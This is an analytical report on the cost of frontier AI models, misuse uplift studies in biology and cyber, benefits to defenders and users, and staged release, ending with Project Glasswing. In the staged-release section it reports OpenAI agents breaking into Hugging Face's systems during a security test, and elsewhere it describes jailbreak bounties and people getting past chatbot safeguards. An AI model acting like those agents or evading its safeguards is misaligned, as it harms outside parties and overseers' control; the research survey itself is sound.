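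List prices have also fallen. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but followed no steady trend for flagships. Halving every 1.1 years is much slower than a fivefold yearly fall because Du grouped models by price, not ability, and a cheap model in 2026 can do far more than one in 2023. The tiers also distort the result a little. Du counts a model as a flagship if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model that falls below that price leaves the category.

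### When a $1,000 task costs $20

A task that costs $1,000 has to become 50 times cheaper to cost $20. If the price falls by a factor of *f* each year, this takes ln(50) / ln(*f*) years, which is about 2.4 years at a fivefold decline and 1.7 years at a tenfold one. Because the estimates are uncertain, the wait could be much longer. It is 4.4 years at the low end of the GPQA interval and more than seven years at the rate for the least capable models.

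The calculation assumes that the trend of 2024 and 2025 continues and holds for the task in question. A $1,000 task is almost certainly a long agent job, and the evidence for the trend is weakest for such jobs. The calculation also assumes that somebody sells the capability to the public at the lower price, which a developer may decline to do if the capability is dangerous. It applies only to a fixed level of performance, and in 2.4 years the best models will probably be doing other tasks that cost $1,000 or more.

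One comparison suggests a faster decline. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) states that GPT-5.6 Luna performs like the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task, a 17-fold fall. OpenAI chose the comparison to advertise a price cut, so it probably favors Luna.

### Prices in 2026

The table gives standard API prices in dollars per million tokens.

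| Model | Date of price | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | $25.00 | $125.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, at launch | 9 July 2026 | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | 30 July 2026 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10.00 | $50.00 |
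| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | $8.00 | $40.00 |

When GPT-5.6 Luna came out, it cost a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship from eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares the two on the 23 benchmarks OpenAI reported for both. Luna scored higher on 9, including 7 of the 10 tests of professional and agent work, and lower on the other 14. It was far worse at finding details in very long documents (41% against 82%). Customers who didn't need GPT-5.5's particular strengths could therefore get most of its usefulness for a fifth of the price.

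Three weeks later OpenAI cut Luna's price by another 80% and credited more efficient software. The two gains it quantified, a 20% lower cost of serving the model and a 15% improvement in generating tokens, would together reduce costs by only about 30%. The rest must have come from other engineering work, a smaller profit margin or both. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to competition, especially from cheap Chinese open-weight models. Prices cut because of competition can rise again. OpenAI's August discount on GPT-5.6 Sol, from $5 and $30 to $4 and $20, was a promotion guaranteed only until 21 November, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on the company's developer forum.

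At the highest level of capability, Mythos Preview was available only to a small group of vetted organisations. Cabili (2026), in *Anthropic is releasing a public version of its Mythos AI model*, reported that Anthropic charged 60% less for Fable 5, its first public model of that class. Anthropic described the launch as a step towards bringing advanced AI to as many users as possible. By November, the two leading American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, charged the same price for their flagship models; *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex, lists OpenAI's price. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also promised better results with fewer output tokens, which would further lower the cost of a task.

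The models that are both cheap and capable change within months. Kaliaperumal concluded in August that OpenAI's mid-range models no longer served a purpose, because a Luna or Sol setting always offered better value than GPT-5.6 Terra. But in October, GPT-6.1 Terra was the cheapest of the ten highest-scoring models that Artificial Analysis compared, at $0.96 a task. Much cheaper models exist for people who can accept weaker results. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a data-analysis task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and at most $0.055 with the Chinese model GLM. The best open-weight models that people could download in October scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, below Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model.

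### What $20 and $100,000 buy

Individual paid plans typically cost about $20 a month. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in its Pro plan, so a subscriber can use the same model as a large company, but not as much. At API prices, $20 buys 500,000 tokens of Fable's output, with nothing left for input, and the average task on the Artificial Analysis index costs more than that. Subscribers may get more than $20 worth of use, because their plans limit usage instead of charging by the token, but a provider has to keep those limits low enough to cover its costs. It may also run short of chips. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions for only about two weeks and then charge extra until supply caught up with demand.

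Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, and experts had not found it in two years of review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of usage, equivalent to more than 400 years of a $20 monthly subscription.

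A customer could have bought 800 million tokens of Mythos Preview's output for $100,000. The same number of tokens would cost $32,000 from Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, though newer models often use more tokens. If the cost of a $100,000 project fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, it would reach $1,000 in two to three years and $20 in about four to five. Until then, researchers without a large grant or an employer willing to pay can use a frontier model, but not for projects this expensive.

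Gundlach and colleagues worry that the gap will grow. Many consumers can now use the best models, but if the cost of running them keeps rising, access may become concentrated among organisations with large budgets.

### Who pays for free use

Every free conversation costs the provider money. Subscribers and business customers cover part of this cost, as do advertisers in some countries. Investors cover the rest because they expect later profits. OpenAI, for example, announced $40 billion of new funding in March 2025. Free users also contribute data, since OpenAI can train on their conversations unless they opt out.

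Whether this can last depends mostly on which model free users get. The message counts from Chatterji and colleagues imply a little under four messages a day per weekly user in mid-2025. If an average message involves 2,000 tokens of input, including the earlier conversation, and 400 tokens of output, it costs 0.04 cents at API prices with GPT-6 Luna and 4 cents with GPT-6 Astra. A year of use then costs roughly 55 cents per person with Luna and $55 with Astra.

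About one in twelve ChatGPT users pays, so each subscriber has to support eleven free users. Serving those eleven for a year would cost about $6 with Luna and about $600 with Astra, while a $20 monthly subscription brings in $240. The true figures will differ because API prices are not the same as costs, some subscribers pay less than $20, and free users also create images, upload files and use reasoning. Subscriptions could pay for Luna even if free use cost ten times as much as this estimate, but they could not pay for Astra.

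A free tier built on a small model looks sustainable without investors' money, and falling prices should make it more so. This fits OpenAI's decision to lift the cap on free text chats just after the 80% cut in Luna's API price. Free use of the most expensive models would last only as long as somebody was willing to subsidise it. Advertising may not cover the shortfall everywhere, since the people who most need a free tier have little to spend, and advertisers usually pay less to reach them.

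### Price as a safety measure

A developer could try to limit misuse by keeping a dangerous frontier model expensive, but this only helps with harms that require a frontier model. A high price discourages people who are merely curious or who would cause trouble on impulse, and it can make high-volume misuse unprofitable. For example, a million spam messages, each using 300 tokens of input and 200 of output, would cost about $130 with GPT-6 Luna and $10,400 with Claude Fable 5.2. A campaign that brought in $5,000 would make a profit with Luna and a loss with Fable. But a spammer has no reason to use Fable, because a cheap model writes spam well enough.

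Those harms are the most likely to attract people with money. A criminal group that expects to steal millions can treat $100,000 as a business expense, and an intelligence service would hardly notice it. Anthropic's pricing suggests that it doesn't rely on cost for protection either. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists the same $8 and $40 for both models, although Mythos has fewer safeguards. Anthropic instead keeps Mythos from the public by choosing who may use it.

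A high price excludes many people who would do no harm. A $20 monthly subscription takes 12% of the income of someone who earns $2,000 a year. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may want to use a model to search it for flaws before an attacker does, but the volunteer earns nothing from finding one, while the attacker may earn a great deal. The same price is therefore a bigger obstacle to the volunteer.

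A high price can still delay misuse by people with few resources. Someone with $1,000 could not have paid for the HAWK project in 2026 and, on the trends above, may have to wait two or three years for the cost to fall far enough. It is not known how many dangerous people are in this group, and honest users with the same budget face the same delay. A developer could give free credits to students, volunteers and researchers in poor countries, but it would then have to check who they were. If those checks were reliable, the developer could also use them to keep dangerous users out and would have little need for a high price.

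## What wider access does to misuse and to protection against it

Free web access to a model helps an attacker or a defender only if they could not get similar help elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) therefore divides the people concerned into three groups in its mathematical model of release decisions.

Well-resourced attackers, such as intelligence services and organised criminal groups, can steal a model's weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a rival's model, so a public web page gives them little they could not get anyway. Opportunistic attackers, such as a teenager who wants to break into a school's computers or a swindler who cannot write convincing English, have few of these options. Their numbers grow as access gets easier and cheaper. Most defenders, such as volunteers who maintain free software or the one person who looks after a small hospital's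 computers, are scattered and short of money. Commey points out that more defenders also means more kinds of defender, who look after programs, languages and places that a single large security team would never reach.

### How much harm easier access adds

For opportunistic attackers, a simple formula gives the harm that access adds in a year:

added harm = users × share intending harm × share who lacked the means before × added chance of success × damage per success

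Suppose a model has 1.2 billion users, as many as ChatGPT has each week, and one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, intends serious harm. If half of them lacked the means before, 600 people can now make a serious attempt. If each tries once a year and the model raises the chance of success by one percentage point, six more attempts succeed each year. At $1 million of damage each, the added harm is $6 million a year. All of these figures are invented except the number of users.

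Doubling any factor doubles the result, but some factors are much less certain than others. The ranges below are also illustrative.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 1.2 billion | 1.4 billion | 1.4 |
| Share intending serious harm | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Share who lacked the means | 30% | 50% | 90% | 3 |
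| Added chance of success (percentage points) | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Damage per success | $10,000 | $1 million | $10 billion | 1 million |

The expected harm depends most on the damage per crime, and so on the type of crime. If a catastrophe would cause $10 billion in damage and the model added only 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success, the same 600 people would cause one extra catastrophe about every 17 years. The expected harm would be $600 million a year, a hundred times the figure for the ordinary crime. Within any one type of crime, the damage varies much less, and the added chance of success becomes the most important unknown.

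The factors in the formula are not independent. A chat page brings in people who can't program, which raises both the number of users and the share who lacked the means to attack computers. The formula also leaves out any harm that defenders prevent and attackers who already had the means but now work faster.

Making one step of an attack more likely to succeed does not necessarily increase the final harm proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which models made novices five times as successful at laboratory work. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Laboratory work is only one part of a biological attack, and people other than novices might attempt one.

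### Trials in biology

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. The most direct way to measure it is to give one group a model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare the results.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a real laboratory how language models affect novices' performance. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to work with or without the models. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for producing a virus. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments. The model group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

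Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with anything from a 76% fall in the success rate to a rise of 2.6 times. However, people with models did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success 1.4 times as likely, though it could not exclude a slight negative effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

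Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This offers another explanation for a result that some people took as evidence that laboratory skill is a barrier text cannot remove. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method at the computer before starting the manual work. The original study had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials, but many had ordered several things and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into their last attempt with the right materials and method, and 12 of them succeeded. This puts the success rate for the manual work at up to 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. Models from 2026 no longer give this wrong advice and cope better with badly written questions,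 so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

Models already helped novices a great deal with biology work done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study used eight sets of problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. On three of the four sets that experts also attempted, novices with models beat experts without them, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

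The study had only 57 participants, and its design was uneven. The ten without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models, while the 47 with one usually did one task each. The essay *Novice Uplift?* objects that the multiplier hides a low level of competence, since accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%. That is a fair description of the average novice, but a rare attacker may be more capable than average and can keep trying.

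Amazon ran a much larger study before releasing one of its models. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. The team counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this test, and the biological plans improved least. Amazon changed the model's training and its content filter, and the radiological result fell below the threshold when the team tested again. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are expert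 guesses about what would have worked.

Studies like these lag behind the models. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, but its results did not appear until February 2026. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running one every six months, and says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

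### Trials and tests in computer security

A model can do more of the work in a computer attack than in an attack that needs a laboratory. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the trial gave 157 people three practice attacks to carry out. Half of them could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

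Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without a model. On the easiest one, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. However, most of the estimates were not statistically significant. The novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that the models mainly helped them get started. Half of the people with models received refusals, and 40% of those people needed at least three more attempts to get an answer.

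In the illustrative formula, an increase of 18 percentage points in the chance of success would mean 108 extra successes a year among 600 people. It is hard to distinguish that increase from no increase with a trial of this size. A practice attack is also easier than a real one, because nobody is trying to stop it.

The models have improved greatly since then. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models in 2025 could complete apprentice-level security tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI also estimates models' "time horizon", the length of task they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. It revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier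 projections*, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. The revision raised the implied annual growth from 2.8-fold to nearly sixfold.

RAND changed its conclusion within a month of publishing the trial. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with people in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* and judged that the models of April 2026 had made cyberattacks much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. The novices of 2025 had to understand and act on a model's advice, but an agent can carry out the steps itself, so the user's skill matters less.

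Skilled people may still gain more than beginners. The security training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not in a three-day contest. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for beginners. Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so those that did may have differed in other ways. The contest also predates the agents in RAND's second study by some months.

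### Misuse that providers have caught

Providers of hosted models look for misuse, ban the accounts responsible and publish some of the cases. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 described a criminal who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not have written the difficult parts without Claude. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at American companies, although some could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. Another offender used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

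The ransomware seller fits the description of an opportunistic attacker who gained new abilities from a model. The North Korean workers were unskilled but had state backing, so they resembled both opportunistic and well-resourced attackers in some ways. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a clearer case of a well-resourced attacker, a group it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work.

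OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) says the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. OpenAI judged that these networks had mostly added AI to methods they already used, gaining speed but no new abilities. If so, AI modestly helped people who were already criminals. The report offers little evidence about people who would never have tried such crimes without a model.

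These reports show that misuse happens, but not how common it is. A provider counts only the cases it detects. It cannot see an offender who spreads requests over many accounts so that each looks harmless, or who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. A rise in published cases may reflect more misuse or more investigators. The companies also choose what to publish, and publishing a case of a banned account advertises their monitoring. Bengio and colleagues found that harm from AI-generated scams, blackmail and sexual images was well documented, but systematic data on its extent remained limited.

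A provider also cannot know what would have happened without the model. The ransomware seller might have given up, hired a programmer or used another company's model, and the added harm differs greatly in each case. Reports of violence raise the same problem. Solaiman and colleagues note that people planning terrorist attacks have consulted popular chatbots, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* mentions a study of terrorist groups that trick commercial chatbots into ignoring their safeguards. But an attacker who asked a chatbot for information available in a library may have gained only convenience.

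### Marginal risk and small increments

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue for judging misuse by marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do. If a search engine already explains how to make a poison, a model that gives the same explanation is not dangerous for that reason alone. The paper is about open-weight models, but the reasoning applies to any release. To estimate marginal risk, an analyst has to describe the threat, the risk that exists without the model and the defences already in place. The analyst then needs evidence of added risk, an account of how hard it would be to defend against, and a statement of the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse against this list and found that most had skipped some of the steps. Many had shown that a model could do something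 harmful without comparing it with anything else.

Companies now use the argument when they decide on releases. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the company's first open-weight model, Beam, as a "Limited" risk in biology, chemistry, computer attacks and loss of control, meaning that it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open-weight models. A score of 31% is better than the median expert's. But four other models scored 60% or more, so someone who already had one of them would gain almost nothing from Beam. Beam might have looked much more dangerous if it had been compared with the internet alone, which was the baseline in most of the trials above.

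A critic can reply that small increments add up. If ten releases each raise the risk by 10% over the one before, each developer can call its own contribution small, but the risk ends up 2.6 times as high. Small increments also add up across people. Among 600 newly able attackers, raising the chance of success by half a percentage point would mean three more successful attacks a year, but no trial described here would have detected that increase, and Amazon's threshold would have excluded it by design.

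Releasing a model adds no misuse risk, however many people use it, if they already have a substitute that is as good and as easy to use. The disagreement over marginal risk is therefore largely about whether would-be offenders would have used the substitute. Well-resourced attackers probably would have, so the argument that release adds little risk works well for them, but it is weaker for opportunists. ChatGPT attracted millions of people who had never used the similar models on OpenAI's API. A developer that makes a capability free and easy to use can therefore add risk even if the capability already exists elsewhere.

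In a misuse evaluation, the choice of attacker matters as much as the choice of baseline. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticizes developers for often not stating which attackers they have in mind, and proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including skill, money and the time they are prepared to spend. A trial with undergraduates cannot rule out that a model would help a malicious trained biologist, who needs less help to become dangerous.

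### What defenders and other users gain

Small benefits across a vast population add up in the same way. In computer security, they can reach people who never use the model, because repairing a flaw in a program protects everyone who runs it.

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025) describes an early example by the security researcher Sean Heelan. He tested whether o3, an OpenAI model that anyone could pay to use, could find a flaw he had already discovered in part of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. It found the flaw in 8 of 100 attempts. When Heelan gave it a larger part of the program, it found the known flaw only once in 100 attempts but also reported a serious flaw that was new to him, which the Linux developers repaired. Those 100 attempts cost a little over $100. There were several false alarms for every correct report, and Heelan had the expertise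 to tell the two apart.

People who use language models to look for security flaws, but can't tell real flaws from false ones, create work for defenders. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) describes this problem at curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that about a fifth of the security reports curl received in the first half of that year were AI-generated rubbish, and only about 5% of all reports described a real flaw. Volunteers still had to spend time on every report. Models have improved since then, so a smaller share of reports should be false alarms, but easier access also brings in more people to send reports.

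After someone finds a flaw, somebody also has to write the repair, and every hospital or school that runs the program has to install it. An attacker needs only one machine whose owner hasn't. The benefit of wide access therefore depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws they find. Governments can pay for some defences directly. The British government and several companies have committed up to £300 million to a laboratory that will use AI against biological threats, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

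Ordinary people also use language models to protect themselves from scams. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to check whether something was a scam up to three times as often as others used it to run scams. This estimate doesn't measure the losses prevented or caused, and a single scammer can write to thousands of people.

In medicine, the best results come from giving a model to health workers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some staff had a tool based on an OpenAI model that warned them of possible mistakes. According to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records, staff with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. There was no significant difference in how patients felt afterwards. OpenAI took part in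 the study, and the clinics trained and encouraged their staff to use the tool.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever sources they normally would. The model users left out important details or overlooked the right suggestion among several. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones ask better questions. Novices in biology also got less out of the models than the models could provide. An interface that closes this gap for patients will probably also close it for attackers.

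In education, too, the effects depend on how people use the model. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Nigeria in which secondary-school students practised English with a GPT-4 chatbot after school for six weeks. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations more than that of other students, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile. Teachers supervised the sessions, and the comparison group had no extra lessons, so the chatbot may not account for all of the improvement.

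Without such supervision, a model can do the student's work. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students either an ordinary GPT-4 chat, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or only their books. The ordinary chat improved marks on mathematics practice by 48%, but on a later exam taken without it, those students scored 17% lower than students who had used only books. The version with hints raised practice marks by 127% and largely removed the drop in exam scores. Most free chat pages resemble the ordinary chat unless the student chooses a study mode.

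Language help is among the easiest benefits to deliver because a chat page can provide it without a teacher. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied researchers whose papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Those with Asian names at Asian institutions posted between 43% and 89% more papers after they began using AI, a larger increase than among researchers likely to be native English speakers. Many of the researchers at Asian institutions had presumably spent more time on their English before using AI. However, the number of papers is a poor measure of scientific progress.

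### Harm to the users themselves

Some people come to harm through their own use of a chatbot. The best-known cases concern Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that it had designed the product to make children dependent and had failed to protect them. Other families filed similar suits, including one over the death of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with several families. Because of the settlements, no court decided whether the chatbot had caused these deaths.

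Character.AI did not need a frontier model to attract these users. The danger came from long, emotional conversations with a character who was always available, which a cheap model can sustain. Holding back the most capable models would do little to prevent this kind of harm, while free access and an engaging interface make it more likely. Other simple interfaces have made it easier for children to hurt each other. Solaiman and colleagues point to apps that generate fake sexual images, which people, including minors, have used against minors.

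General-purpose chatbots have vulnerable users too. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Two months later OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 1.2 billion users, the same shares would be 1.8 million and 840,000 people a week. These figures do not measure harm from ChatGPT, since many of these people would have been in distress anyway and some may have found help through the conversation. But if the model made things worse for even one in a thousand of the 1.8 million, that would be 1,800 people a week.

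Experiments on this question are rare. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned 981 adults to have different kinds of conversations with ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, and they spent less time with other people. Because participants chose how long to use it, loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. The trial also included no children.

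## How staged release works

None of the trials described so far could have found a failure that affects one user in a million. Such failures often appear only when a great many people use the model, and by then some of them have been harmed. Staged release is a compromise in which a developer opens a model to one group after another, usually starting with its own staff, and uses the time between stages to look for problems and prepare for them. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by publishing successively larger versions. Developers now usually finish one model, then gradually change who can use it and what it will do for them.

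Companies stage releases for at least three reasons, and each calls for different first users and a different end to the stage.

| Reason | Who should go first | When the stage should end |
|---|---|---|
| To learn about failures and misuse | People who resemble later users, under close monitoring | When new problems have become rare |
| To let defenders prepare | People who maintain widely used software and networks | When they have installed the important repairs |
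| To ration computing capacity | Whoever pays most, or whoever the company most wants to keep | When the company has enough chips |

A company can have all three reasons at once. Who gets access first and what ends each stage are often better evidence of its purpose than its announcement.

### What a developer can learn at each stage

No company has published criteria in the form below. The last column gives reasonable ones.

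| Stage | What the developer can learn | What stays hidden | When to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the model behaves in long, real tasks | Deliberate misuse, and use by people without technical skill | The model stays within its permissions, and tests have established its dangerous abilities |
| External testers | How experts get past the safeguards | How often ordinary users will meet a problem | Known methods no longer work, and new ones take long enough to find that the developer can respond |
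| Selected partners | How useful the model is on real systems, and how often safeguards block honest work | Misuse by strangers | Defenders have made the important repairs, or the safeguards are good enough without them |
| Paying users | How often things go wrong among strangers, and what misuse they attempt | Problems of people who can't or don't pay | Serious incidents are rare, and staff could handle the alarms from a much larger group |
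| Free users | Very rare failures, and differences between countries, languages and ages | What would have happened without the model | Before publishing weights: the model is acceptably safe with every safeguard removed |
| Open weights | What researchers find when they can inspect and change the model | Most uses, because copies leave no record with the developer | There is no later stage and no way back |

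Internal use also carries risks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer security test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI now requires a new model to pass an alignment check, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend, before staff may use it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also tested its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence about how Astra behaves with OpenAI's programmers, but the public may use it in ways those programmers are unlikely to, such as trying to build a weapon or asking for medical advice in Burmese.

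The external testers who try to misuse the model are few and have limited time. Before the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. Participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one. The UK AI Security Institute had also made progress towards one in a short initial test, which was a reason to give the institute more time. By comparison, if one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users spent a minute a week trying to get past its safeguards, they would spend a total of 20,000 hours a week.

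Selected partners use the model for real work, so they may discover problems that tests don't cover. They are also the people least likely to misuse it, because the developer chose them for that reason. The public benefits from what partners learn only if they can share it. Quartz (2026) reported that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US Congress, argued that no contract should stop Anthropic's partners from warning others about urgent security risks.

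Good results with a hosted model are little help in deciding whether to publish its weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the safeguards away. At every stage before publication of the weights, the developer can restrict access again. It should decide in advance what would lead it to do that, because after a launch it has customers and revenue to lose.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

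On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to offer to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found a flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to secure important software. More than 40 others got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage for the work.

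Anthropic wanted to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test the safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model, in effect staging the release by model as well as by user. It did not say how well the safeguards would have to work or promise to wait until defenders had repaired their software.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported the first results on 22 May. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them in their own software. Some had also repaired many flaws; Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Progress was much slower in the open-source software that Anthropic was scanning itself, where Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability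 disclosure dashboard*, passed on the disclosure and repair totals to a security mailing list. Anthropic had told maintainers about 1,596 flaws, and they had repaired 97 (6%). Of the 530 flaws rated serious, they had repaired 75 (14%).

Anthropic gave three explanations. Maintainers normally have 90 days to repair a flaw before the finder publishes it, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers had probably made repairs without announcing them. But many were overloaded, and a few had asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took an average of two weeks to repair after someone confirmed it was real.

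Repairing flaws depended more on having people to do the work than on having access to the best model. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, without having to wait for a volunteer. Keeping Mythos Preview private for longer would have helped open-source projects only if somebody had used the time to check and repair the flaws it found.

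On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a public release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

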